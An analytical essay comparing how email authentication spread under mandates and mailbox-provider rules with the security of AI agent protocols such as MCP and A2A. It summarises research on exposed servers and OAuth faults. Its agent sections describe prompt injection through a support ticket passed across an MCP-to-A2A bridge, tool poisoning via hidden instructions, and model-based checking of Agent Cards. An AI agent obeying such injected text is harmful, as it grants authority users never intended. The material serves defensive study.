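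This goes further than Herr and Levine's advice to put a question mark before doubtful SPF sources, by removing every SPF source from the decision. The drawback is that Acme loses SPF as a backup, so if something damages the DKIM signature in transit, the message fails DMARC even when it came directly from Acme's own server.

The researchers sent pairs of messages to 15 mail services to test whether they would handle Split Alignment correctly. Both messages in a pair should have had the same DMARC result, so a difference in delivery suggested a software fault or a private policy. Every service treated legitimate Split Alignment mail as well as ordinary authenticated mail.

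Proton Mail, Naver, Tuta and Seznam all passed some of the forged messages that should have failed strict alignment. Proton Mail, Naver and Tuta delivered them to the inbox and later fixed the fault. Seznam put them in the spam folder and kept its behaviour, calling it a "conscious choice aimed at improving overall deliverability". A scan of DNS records could not have found these faults, because the domain owner's settings were correct and the error was on the receiving side.

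### How many MCP servers there are

Counts of MCP servers range from hundreds to tens of thousands, mainly because researchers count different things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which covers code published up to February 2026, found 73,338 possible servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and in Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that were not usable servers left 19,388.

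These are published programs, and each might run on thousands of computers or on none. Bucknall and colleagues compared the larger count with the number of hosts on the early internet, but a host was a machine connected to the network, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much faster MCP has spread.

Scans of the internet count running servers instead. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys had identified more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They gathered 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

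### Public servers with and without a login

Zhou and colleagues then recorded how each of the 7,973 servers controlled access.

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |

These results only partly fit the prediction of late adoption. MCP's first login rules came out in March 2025, and this study, published in May 2026, found some form of authentication on almost 60% of public servers. DMARC adoption was still below 5% more than three years after its 2015 publication. One likely reason for the difference is that web developers already knew how to protect a service with a key or an OAuth login, while DMARC was new to mail administrators.

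Many of the open servers may have had little to protect. The researchers examined a random selection and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

In July 2026, Padilla searched 11 sources, including developer sites and MCP catalogues, confirmed 640 running servers and tested 414. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth login. Some of these may have used keys instead, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is the share of servers with either a key or no authentication, which was lower at 69.55%. Padilla's percentage may have been raised because servers without a login are easier to test.

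Padilla also tested for faults behind the login and found 68 serious enough to report. One let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access control. Anyone who can call such a tool may be able to take over the machine it runs on.

### Faults in OAuth logins

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether servers with OAuth had set it up safely. They chose servers with Dynamic Client Registration, an older method for clients to register themselves, because they could test these without arranging access to each one. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised this feature. The researchers removed duplicates, broken servers, servers behind company access controls and other unsuitable cases, and found at least one fault in each of the 119 that remained.

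| Fault | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| An unknown client can register any address to receive the login code | 114 |
| A client can omit PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| The approval page does not show where the code will go | 72 |
| The server does not strictly check the address against the registered one | 28 |
| A client can use the same code twice | 6 |

An attacker could exploit the most common fault by registering a client called "Birch Assistant" with an address on the attacker's own website, then sending Dana a link to Acme's real login page. If she approves the request, Acme's authorization server sends the login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not help, because the attacker started the login and already has the secret. Dana might notice a strange address on the approval page, but 72 of the servers did not show the address.

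Of the 119 servers that offered automatic registration and that the researchers could test, 115 (96.6%) had a fault in client registration. Those 115 make up less than 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the fault rate among the untested servers could be higher or lower.

Faulty OAuth is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. MCP may be worse on this point, although the two samples are quite different. A server can require a login and still let an attacker gain a user's access, much as a domain can publish DMARC and remain open to forgery.

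Some of the faults arose where one login depended on another. Of the 119 servers, 81 connected to an outside service on the user's behalf. Twelve required PKCE from the user's assistant but did not use it for their own login to the outside service. Seven let an attacker change the address where the server would send a code after the outside login, and one of these also had the first fault. These cases support the prediction that layered checks leave gaps between layers, because the protection on the first login did not extend to the next.

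### Few public Agent Cards

Researchers have had much less to measure with A2A. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains and collected 310 Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may be using A2A mainly on private networks, or they may have announced support for it without using it much. A public scan cannot distinguish between these explanations.

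Card signatures are optional, so at most 310 cards in this collection are signed. Even 310 signed cards would be a small sample for judging whether signing works in practice.

Many public cards may not follow A2A's format. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a report generated with AI, counts 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card but only ten whose card a standard client can read. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports the same problem, found while building a public collection of cards. Both come from the same website, so they are not independent evidence. If the count is right, about 85% of these organisations have an unreadable card, while only 1.1% of DMARC records in the 2025 scan were invalid. Clients built to accept broken cards may also accept cards with missing security information.

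Even a card with a valid signature could make false claims. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore built a checker that uses a language model to look for manipulation, such as hidden instructions or a weather agent that offers to trade cryptocurrency. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks, so an operator who ran the checker with the weakest model would miss most attacks like these.

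### Testing the protocols' own rules

Scans find mistakes by individual operators, but the protocol may also permit something unsafe. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for such gaps by turning the written rules of five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, into small mathematical models. A program then searched every state that each model could reach for violations of 11 security principles. One principle concerns delegation:

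```
permissions A gives to B  ⊆  permissions A originally had
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. If Birch's assistant may only read invoices, it must not be able to give a bookkeeping agent permission to pay them.

The program found 33 violations across the five protocols. Many were gaps that Zheng and Zhang think a protocol should close, not breaches of its existing rules. For example, A2A sets no limit on delegation, so an agent can break the delegation principle while following A2A. MCP is a clearer case of non-compliance because, Zheng and Zhang report, its rules require servers to clean tool output, but its official software did not do so.

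The researchers also ran 42 tests on live software, covering some reference servers and the official kits for two protocols. They confirmed that some violations occurred there too, but are withholding the details until developers have had time to respond, so readers cannot yet judge how serious those violations are.

The models performed worst when Zheng and Zhang combined protocols. Across five combined models, 20 of the 21 safety properties they checked failed. Testing each protocol alone would not have revealed any of these failures.

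Suppose Birch uses a program called a bridge to connect its MCP tools to A2A agents. An MCP tool fetches a support ticket containing a prompt injection, and the bridge passes the text to an A2A agent. That agent follows the injected instruction and gives another agent more authority than Dana intended. MCP has no rule about what happens on the A2A side, A2A has none about the ticket, and neither protocol requires a log of what the bridge did.

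A bridge can also let an attacker bypass user consent. If only one of the two protocols requires consent before a payment, the attacker can try to send the payment through the other. In another combined model, one MCP server passed requests to a second, and all five safety properties failed. Zheng and Zhang consider this combination the most widely used of those they studied.

The researchers chose the properties, and their models contained only two or three agents, so the 20 failures out of 21 don't show how many real systems are vulnerable. Each failure means the modelled rules allow an attack, but a careful developer could still block it in the bridge. Both protocols have changed quickly, so the results may not apply to later versions.

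*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) points out that MCP does not require clients to verify which provider a tool belongs to before running it. An assistant connected to several MCP servers might therefore mistakenly run another server's tool when it needs Acme's payment tool, even if both servers passed every login check. Email had a similar gap before DMARC tied authentication checks to the visible sender.

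### What scans cannot show

All these agent scans depend on public information. Zhou and colleagues could not see servers inside company networks or behind some protective services, and Stein counted only published code. Private servers may be safer because fewer people can reach them, but they may also have weaker logins because their operators rely on the network to keep strangers out. The company with the exposed customer database had meant it for internal use and mistakenly left it without a login.

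Email scans can cover almost any domain, but a DNS record does not show how much mail the domain sends or whether anyone has tried to forge mail from it. Counting every domain equally gives an abandoned hobby site the same weight as a bank. Scanning only lists of popular websites partly solves this problem, since a popular site may send no mail and a little-known supplier may send invoices worth millions.

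The scans' percentages also describe opportunities for attackers rather than actual harm. Zhou and colleagues stopped before taking over real users' accounts, for ethical reasons, and a weak DMARC policy does its owner no harm unless someone exploits it. Estimating losses would require records of actual attacks, including how the attacker got in and whether authentication would have made a difference.

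### Whether agent servers improve faster

Mail domains change their DMARC setup slowly. Länge and colleagues found that 89.33% of domains kept the same setup throughout the eight months they studied. Some of the apparent changes may have been temporary faults, because the researchers counted a domain they could not reach as having no DMARC. Some of the 2,160 domains that appeared to move to the recommended setup may only have become reachable again.

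Public MCP servers change much faster, but not necessarily for the better. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Nine of the missing servers had critical faults, and their operators had either fixed them or taken them offline. Most of this turnover probably comes from developers starting and stopping short-lived projects. Taking down a faulty server protects its users, but its replacement may have the same fault.

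To measure updating, researchers would need to follow the same servers over time and record which version of MCP each one supports. This should be feasible, because servers have traditionally sent this information when a client connects. Repeating the login tests would also show whether operators had fixed the faults or only installed newer software.

For now, indirect evidence suggests that many operators lag behind the rules. MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested would accept a login without PKCE or with a weak form of it. The researchers suspect that developers did the minimum needed to make connections work and left out checks that users would not notice. AI coding tools may have made this easier. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. The same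 tools could also speed up repairs, but only on servers that someone still maintains.

Abandoned MCP servers may disappear sooner than abandoned mail records. An old SPF record costs nothing to keep and can remain in the DNS for years after everyone has forgotten it, but a server stops working when its owner stops paying for hosting or the hosting company shuts it down.

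## What happened when large receivers required authentication

Between 2017 and 2025, the US government, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft each began requiring some senders to authenticate their email. These rules are rough natural experiments because each took effect on a known date, for a known group of senders, after years of voluntary adoption. Senders responded quickly, but it is much less clear how much fraud fell.

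### The federal order of 2017

On 16 October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued *BOD 18-01*, which ordered civilian federal agencies to secure their email. *BOD 18-01* gave them 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records, with a DMARC policy of at least "none", and a year to reach "reject" on every domain they had registered and every host that sent mail. Agencies had to report progress every 30 days, and the department scanned their domains to check. The department relied on its legal authority rather than a threat to refuse agencies' mail.

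Agari, an email security company, found 15% of executive-branch domains at "reject" in January 2018 and 52% of government domains there by July, according to eWeek's *US Gov’t Outpacing Enterprises in Adopting DMARC Email Security Policy* (2018). At the October deadline, the counts disagreed:

| Who counted | Domains that met the order |
|---|---|
| Agari | 74% of 1,144 |
| Global Cyber Alliance | 67% |
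| Proofpoint | 60.5% of 1,311 |
| Valimail, a week earlier | Half of 1,315 |

The Agari and Valimail counts come from SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018), and the Global Cyber Alliance's from Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018). The counts differ partly because they used different lists of domains, and Proofpoint also checked SPF. The starting point is also uncertain. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* reports that 20% of domains had any DMARC record in October 2017, while *The Coverage Gap* (2026) gives about 14%, rising to over 91% within eighteen months. The increase was large and fast by every count.

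The order did not cover private companies, so they serve as a rough control group. In July 2018, just over half of government domains were at "reject", compared with only 5% of the Fortune 500, a gap too wide for general enthusiasm for DMARC to explain.

Agencies had an easier task than companies in one respect. Valimail found that 63% of the compliant domains did not send email, and an owner can set "reject" on a domain that sends none without risking real mail. By that count, only about 240 of the 1,315 domains both sent mail and met the order. Agari similarly found that only 28 of the 278 domains with no policy or a policy of "none" did not send email, so most of the domains remaining at the deadline were the harder ones.

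None of these counts measured phishing. *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace*, a critique of the order, objected that attackers "routinely overcome the protections afforded" by DMARC.

### Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook set conditions

In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication on all mail sent to its users. Kumaran (2023), who managed security products for Gmail, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages those users received had since fallen by 75%. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo adopted similar ones.

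Google's *Email sender guidelines* require ordinary senders to use SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders, which send about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, need both, plus a DMARC record. Either SPF or DKIM must also align with the visible From domain. Google counts subdomains together, so 2,500 messages from acme.example and 2,500 from news.acme.example make Acme a bulk sender. A domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classified as a bulk sender, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

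Gmail penalizes some failures more severely than others. It may refuse a bulk sender's message outright if the message fails SPF or DKIM. For a missing DMARC record, the only penalty listed in the FAQ is the loss of help with delivery problems, although Gmail can also slow such mail down with a temporary error. Google is more lenient with forwarders than Yahoo was in 2014. It doesn't require alignment for forwarded and mailing-list messages, but they must carry ARC headers.

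According to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024. Google also said that 50% more bulk senders were following good practice.

Microsoft applied almost the same conditions to Outlook.com on 5 May 2025. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, failing mail goes to the junk folder and may later be rejected if the sender doesn't fix the problem. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported outright rejection from the first day. Microsoft's document is the better guide to its policy, though senders may have faced harsher enforcement. In November 2025 Gmail tightened its enforcement and issued more temporary and permanent rejections.

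| Rule | Who must comply | Penalty | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order, October 2017 | Civilian agencies | Legal duty, with scans and regular reports | From 14–20% with any DMARC record to 50–74% compliant in a year |
| Gmail, 2022 | All senders to Gmail | Failing mail may not arrive | 75% fewer unauthenticated messages received |
| Gmail and Yahoo, February 2024 | Bulk senders (for Gmail, about 5,000 messages a day) | Delays, spam folder, rejection | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail |
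| Outlook.com, May 2025 | Senders of more than 5,000 messages a day | Junk folder, then possible rejection | Hard to separate from the 2024 rules |
| Gmail, November 2025 | Senders that break the existing rules | More rejections | Hard to separate from earlier rules |

### What Google's percentages count

Google's figures measure the success of its own rules and come from its own traffic, which outsiders can't inspect. The 75% figure counts messages that users receive, and users will receive less unauthenticated mail if Gmail turns it away, even if no sender changes anything. The 65% figure counts messages sent, so it is better evidence of how senders behaved.

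If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same comparison, they imply these totals:

```
before:  265 billion / 0.65          = 408 billion a year
after:   408 billion - 265 billion   = 143 billion a year
```

Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails every day. At that rate, Gmail would block 265 billion messages in less than 18 days. Unless Google counts unauthenticated and blocked messages differently, unauthenticated mail was at most about 7% of the volume that Gmail blocked in a year, and most unwanted mail was already authenticated when the 2024 rules took effect.

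The count of unauthenticated messages can also fall without any drop in fraud. Acme's newsletter firm may add a DKIM key, so that the same newsletter now passes. A forger may register acme-billing.example and publish correct authentication records for it. The customer is safer only if the forger gives up or the forged mail no longer gets through.

The bulk-sender rules had no control group, since they covered every large sender at once. Senders just below the threshold of 5,000 messages a day could serve as one. A company that sends 4,800 messages a day is much like one that sends 5,200, so a sharp difference in authentication between senders just below and just above the threshold would be good evidence that the rule caused it. Only Google has the data for that test.

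The timing is the best evidence so far that the requirements drove adoption. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, as the deadline arrived. Valimail sells DMARC services and benefits from such news, but a rush of that size is hard to explain without the deadline, because the standards had been public for more than a decade and had not changed that winter. This supports the prediction that gatekeepers influence adoption more than specifications do.

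Senders often adopted only the minimum. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require a DMARC record but accept a policy of "none", and according to Valimail, most email marketers chose that policy and requested no reports. Two years after the deadline, EasyDMARC, another seller of DMARC services, found that only about 9% of domains combined enforcement with reporting. The federal order, by contrast, required "reject", and at least half of the domains adopted it within a year.

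Better authentication did not coincide with less malicious mail in figures from the internet company Cloudflare. *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compares the mail that Cloudflare scanned in the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, a period that includes Gmail's stricter enforcement. The share from domains without a DMARC policy fell from 6.54% to 5.26%, while the share that Cloudflare classed as malicious rose from 5.37% to 10.71%. Malicious mail might have risen further without the rules. Cloudflare also often revises its figures for recent months, and once cut its estimate for June 2026 from 18.99% to 9.73%.

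### Did national mandates cut phishing?

According to EasyDMARC, the share of phishing emails accepted in the United States, which has a strict mandate, fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2025. This claim is widely repeated, including in BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection*.

EasyDMARC's *National DMARC Enforcement* (2025) describes the same 14.2% as the share of US domains with a policy of "none". The company analysed over 278 million emails from 2023 and more than 115 million from the first four months of 2025, using DMARC reports that passed through its own platform. Those reports contain sending domains, policy results and IP addresses, but no message text, so EasyDMARC couldn't tell a phishing message from a genuine invoice that had failed DMARC because someone forwarded it. It measured what domain owners asked receivers to do with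 failing mail, but the news report presented the figure as a measure of how many phishing messages got through.

The link to national law is also weak. The US order applied only to federal agencies, and its deadline had passed almost five years before the 2023 baseline. Between 2023 and 2025, the obvious new pressure on American companies came from Google and Yahoo, whose rules applied in every country. EasyDMARC's sample consists of domains that use its platform, so a change in its customer mix could also affect the numbers.

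The results for other countries are hard to attribute to mandates alone. The share at "none" fell from 85.1% to 10.1% in Britain and from 89.8% to 22.2% in the Czech Republic, both of which EasyDMARC classes as having strong mandates. But in Germany, which had partial rules, the share at "reject" dropped from 42.6% to 7.9%. In the Netherlands, where the government only recommended DMARC, the share at "none" rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. It would be odd for a fifth of Dutch domains to abandon enforcement in two years, just as the mailbox providers were tightening their rules. A change in which domains EasyDMARC covered seems at least as likely. The federal figures are much better evidence that mandates change policies, because they come from several firms and include a comparison with large companies.

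### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose Acme considers moving to "reject". Its staff must find every server and contractor that sends mail in its name, and a mistake will block real invoices. Customers get much of the benefit, because they are the ones who would have paid the forged invoice. Acme gains only from forgeries that would have cost it money or reputation, and only where the receiving server acts on its policy. A simple model captures the choice:

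```
move to "reject" if   r x B  >  C

r = share of Acme's recipients whose mail servers act on the policy
B = Acme's own yearly saving if every server acted on it
C = Acme's yearly cost, including real mail lost by mistake
```

If B is $20,000, C is $12,000 and r is 0.3, Acme would spend $12,000 to save $6,000, so it waits. If r were 0.8, it would save $16,000 and go ahead. Receivers also have reason to wait, because a mail server that refuses unauthenticated mail while few honest senders authenticate will lose messages its users want. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which a secure protocol brings each adopter almost nothing until the others adopt it too.

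A large receiver can get senders to stop waiting by penalizing those that do nothing. If Acme would lose $50,000 of business by failing to reach Gmail users, publishing a record is worthwhile. Agari's founder, Patrick Peterson, told eWeek that publishing "none" was trivial: "You could do it in five minutes." But once Acme has published "none" and its mail passes, Gmail's rule gives it no further reason to move to "reject". Acme again has to compare r × B with C. C is lower than before because the rule has already made Acme authenticate its bulk mail, but most of the gain still goes to other people. This would explain why so many senders stopped at "none".

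PayPal had less need for a rule requiring authentication. Phishers constantly forged its name, so B was large, and its private arrangement with Yahoo raised r for the mail it cared about most. Most companies are forged less often and have no such arrangement.

Operators of MCP servers face a similar tradeoff. Adding a login takes work and may drive away developers who want to try the tool quickly, while much of the harm from a data leak falls on users. Operators of demonstration servers have little reason to add one. Operators whose servers hold their own data or can spend their money have a stronger incentive, and will probably add logins without being required to.

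### What made HTTPS spread

The web had the same problem with encryption and solved more of it. According to Bucknall and colleagues, encryption was at first largely confined to financial transactions because the payment card industry required it there.

Three measures later made HTTPS common, each in a different way. Let's Encrypt offered free, automated certificates, which saved site owners money and work. Browser warnings gave owners a self-interested reason to switch, since visitors might leave. The US rule for federal websites required a large group of sites to adopt HTTPS whether or not others had. According to CISA, the rule let the government outpace the private sector. The Department of Homeland Security's 2017 order went further, requiring agencies to turn off outdated forms of encryption and identify domains that browsers could be told in advance to open only over HTTPS.

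Email never had a good equivalent of the free certificates available to websites. Publishing a DNS record costs almost nothing, but no tool can automatically find every contractor that sends mail for a company. Most mail programs also lacked a warning as prominent as a browser's, so unauthenticated senders faced few consequences until Gmail began refusing their mail.

For agents, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools to scan and certify MCP servers, software kits that warn users about uncertified ones, and purchasing rules under which large companies and government agencies accept only certified servers for critical work. They add that these measures can't promote a protection nobody has defined yet. Gmail could require DKIM because DKIM already existed. A gatekeeper could now require an OAuth login or the issuer check from MCP's July 2026 revision, but there is no settled test for whether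 a server's output is free of prompt injection.

Connections between agents and tools resemble the web more than email in that an MCP client usually connects directly to a remote server, as a browser does to a website. A strict authentication rule would therefore not break legitimate forwarding, except in delegation chains. For example, if a bank refuses every payment request that lacks proof of the user's approval, it may also refuse a legitimate bookkeeping agent whose software can't pass that proof along.

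### Who could refuse an agent or a server

Gmail has power because it can accept or refuse billions of messages. Several kinds of company could hold a similar position between agents and the services they use.

The makers of AI applications are the closest match to mailbox providers, because they can already refuse servers and they have the users that server operators want to reach. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) observe in *Agentic AI* that most agents run on a provider's computers and can call only the servers that the provider permits. A provider could therefore refuse every server without a sound login, and its users' agents would stop connecting to those servers at once.

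The official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, is in a weaker position. Bucknall and colleagues report that it relies on community moderation. It has postponed scanning source code and checking for tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, so a listing is little evidence of a server's safety. The registry also can't stop a client from connecting to an unlisted server. It would become a gatekeeper only if large AI applications accepted only the servers it lists.

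The service that holds the data can also refuse access. Touil (2026), in *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027*, reports that from 1 February 2027 AI agents must reach Gmail data through Google's own MCP servers instead of the Gmail REST API, the older interface that other software uses. On 1 April Google will begin charging for a "Scaled" tier. Like the bulk-sender rules, the MCP requirement is compulsory, with a deadline and a threatened loss of access. It takes effect less than two and a half years after MCP's launch, whereas Gmail waited more than a decade after DKIM before requiring authentication. But it requires agents to use Google's servers, while the email rules let senders use any server that met public standards.

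Other candidates would have narrower powers:

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent gateway, which all its agents' calls pass through | Tools and servers the company has not approved | Protects only that company |
| Cloud and content-delivery firms, which host or carry traffic for many sites | Agents that can't prove who runs them, or servers without a login | Loses customers if rivals are more lenient |
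| Payment networks | Purchases without proof of the user's approval | Covers only payments |

Payment networks may have the best incentive of the three, because they or their members often pay for fraudulent purchases. The card industry's early HTTPS rule protected transactions long before the rest of the web was encrypted, but it did very little for sites that took no payments. A similar rule for agents could secure purchases but do nothing to protect agents that read private documents.

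The email rules suggest that gatekeepers should define compliance carefully. If AI applications required only "an OAuth login", they might repeat the experience with "none". Nearly all the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had a registration fault, yet all of them would have met that requirement. A better rule would require the server to pass a test, such as one checking that it does not send a login code to an address that an unknown client has just registered. Automated tools can run that test and could repeat it every month.

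### What small senders lose

As written, the email rules are fairly easy for small senders to meet. Someone who sends a few hundred messages a day needs only SPF or DKIM. Google identifies the failed check in its error messages. It also applies the rules to its own business customers when they write to personal Gmail accounts. Anyone can meet the authentication requirements without buying anything from Google.

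Delivery depends on more than these published checks. Bulk senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. On a day when Acme sends 5,000 newsletters, that upper limit is about 15 complaints. If Acme exceeds it, Google won't help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below the limit for seven days in a row. Delivery also depends on the filters themselves, which, as Gamba and colleagues point out, give senders no explanation when a message fails to arrive.

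A change at one company can therefore affect everyone who sends mail. *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* (Alaa) reports that the share of measured mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The drop could reflect stricter rules, a new filter or worse mail. Senders would have to adapt to any of these, and they can't avoid Gmail, because the recipient chose it. Google also runs a verified sender programme with its own eligibility rules, and *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026) explains how political campaigns can enrol. Deciding which political senders qualify is a more sensitive power than checking a signature.

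In the 1990s, volunteers began maintaining shared lists of abusive senders. Gamba and colleagues write that the criteria for these lists were relatively transparent and that a listed sender could argue for removal. As spam grew, filtering moved to private systems trained on data that only large providers had. Ordinary users got much cleaner inboxes, but senders lost most of their ability to challenge the rules.

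But the old system had serious faults too. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, cutting off entire regions or providers to stop a few abusers. Gamba and colleagues also concede that their history doesn't show whether better filtering required the loss of open debate.

### Could agent gatekeepers shut out rivals?

The same paper argues that control over agent protocols could narrow what agents can do for their users. Its main example is Google's Chrome browser. In a redesign announced in 2019, Google replaced the interface that ad blockers used to inspect and stop web requests with one that limits how many blocking rules an extension can have active. Google cited security and performance, and it never banned ad blockers, but the change weakened software that interferes with its advertising business.

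An agent gatekeeper could do something similar without refusing anyone. Suppose a small company builds an email assistant that competes with Google's. From February 2027, the assistant will be able to do only what Google's MCP server offers. If the server lacks a function the assistant needs, or Google charges too much for it, the company may lose its customers despite passing every security check. Google would have a legitimate security reason for sending agents through one controlled route, and outsiders would struggle to separate that reason from the commercial one.

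The usual reply to concerns about gatekeepers is that the rules are open. MCP has an open licence, and anyone can run their own client and servers. If a provider refuses too many tools, users can switch to another agent or host one themselves, which does limit the provider's power. The ad-blocking case partly supports this, since Firefox kept the older interface and a leading blocker still works fully there.

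Email's history makes the reply less reassuring, because SMTP is also a fully open protocol. Anyone may run a mail server, but that is of little use to a sender whose customers all have Gmail accounts if Gmail rejects its mail. An open format lets a small company build a compatible product, but doesn't guarantee that the firms with the users or the data will connect to it. Gamba and colleagues accept that anyone can build products compatible with MCP, but argue that keeping it open to smaller players may require support from regulators.

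A rule that any server must pass a published login test is hard for a gatekeeper to abuse, because a rejected operator can run the test, fix the fault and show everyone the result. A requirement to get the gatekeeper's discretionary approval or use its own paid service is easier to abuse. Gamba and colleagues would add a formal way for affected people to challenge a decision, and records that let outsiders check what an agent did. A simpler safeguard is to apply the rule equally to the gatekeeper's own products. Google applies its rules to its own business customers when they write to personal Gmail accounts, and the corresponding test in 2027 will be whether its own assistant has to reach Gmail by the same route as competing assistants.

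## What attackers did next

When Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook made authentication a condition of reaching inboxes, phishers had to meet that condition too. The prediction for this stage was that attackers who couldn't forge a name would register a similar one or use a real account. The available counts suggest that most phishing that reaches people no longer uses a forged sender. It is much harder to show that authentication caused attackers to switch to these other methods.

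### How much phishing forges the sender

*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) examined PhishPot, an open collection of real phishing emails from September 2023 to November 2024. About 10% forged the sender's address. The other 90% came from an account or domain that the attacker controlled and imitated somebody else in the display name or the text. PhishPot has only 794 distinct emails, and a campaign that reached a million people counts the same as one that reached ten.

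PiMRef, a detection tool, identifies the organisation an email appears to come from and looks up that organisation's real domains. It raises an alarm if the sender's domain is not among them and the email contains a call to action. It would miss an email that forged the organisation's exact domain, yet it flagged 739 of the 794 emails. If those flags were correct, at most 55 emails, or about 7%, showed the real domain of the organisation they imitated. Some of the forgers were probably using an uninvolved third party's domain instead. DMARC is a weak defence against that, because a forger who can use any domain can pick one without a DMARC policy.

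Many phishers pose as the recipient's own employer. When the researchers turned off the tool's check for this, its detection rate on a second collection of emails, from 2015 to 2023, fell from 91% to 65%. So roughly a quarter of those emails claimed to come from inside the recipient's organisation but used an outside domain.

### What a DMARC pass was worth in 2020

In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) studied email delivered to thousands of organisations that used the security company Barracuda. They measured clean mail as well as phishing, so we can calculate how much a receiver learned from a DMARC pass. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing and 30.0% of the clean mail passed. These figures are out of date, because many domains had no DMARC record then and their legitimate mail could not pass.

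Bayes' rule combines the two pass rates with the share of all mail that is phishing. If that share is 1%:

```
phishing that passes     0.01 x 0.104 = 0.00104
clean mail that passes   0.99 x 0.300 = 0.29700

phishing share of passing mail
   = 0.00104 / (0.00104 + 0.29700)
   = 0.0035, or about 0.35%
```

A pass therefore cut the chance that a message was phishing from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 290, but a million passing messages would still have included about 3,500 phishing emails. A failure was even less informative. By the same method, 1.28% of failing mail was phishing, barely above the 1% rate for all mail. Out of 10,000 messages, blocking every failure would have stopped 90 of the 100 phishing emails, along with 6,930 clean ones.

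The 1% is an assumption. Luo and colleagues had about 218,000 phishing emails and roughly 2 billion clean ones for that month, or about one phishing email for every 9,000 clean ones. At that rate, about one in 26,000 messages that passed was phishing.

As more honest senders adopt DMARC, authentication becomes more useful for catching forgeries and less useful for recognising honest mail. Suppose 95% of clean mail and 60% of phishing now pass (both figures are invented). If 1% of mail is phishing, a failing message would have a 7.5% chance of being phishing, which makes failure a much better warning than in 2020. A passing message would have a 0.63% chance, which makes a pass less reassuring than it was then.

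The 2020 figures cover only delivered mail, so they leave out forgeries that servers refused outright. Barracuda's detectors looked for phishing that contained a link, so a fake invoice with bank details and no link would probably have counted as clean. But the researchers also built a classifier for live use, and authentication results were its least important input. Mail that passed both SPF and DKIM made up 10.1% of the phishing and 10.0% of the clean mail.

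Plain forgery had not disappeared. In January 2021, a single server at an IP address rented from Amazon sent 1,324 of the phishing emails, using apparently forged "noreply" addresses at 388 domains.

### Why security companies' figures disagree

Security companies often report that phishing passes email authentication at far higher rates than the 10.4% Luo and colleagues reported for 2020. In its 2023 phishing report, Cloudflare said that 89% of unwanted messages passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Darktrace, which sells email filtering, reported that 70% of the phishing emails it detected in 2024 had passed DMARC.

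Part of the gap is real change, because DMARC spread in the meantime and attackers can publish records for their own domains. But the companies also count different things. An attacker who passes SPF for an unrelated envelope domain passes one of Cloudflare's three checks but may still fail DMARC. "Unwanted" mail can also include spam that doesn't impersonate anyone.

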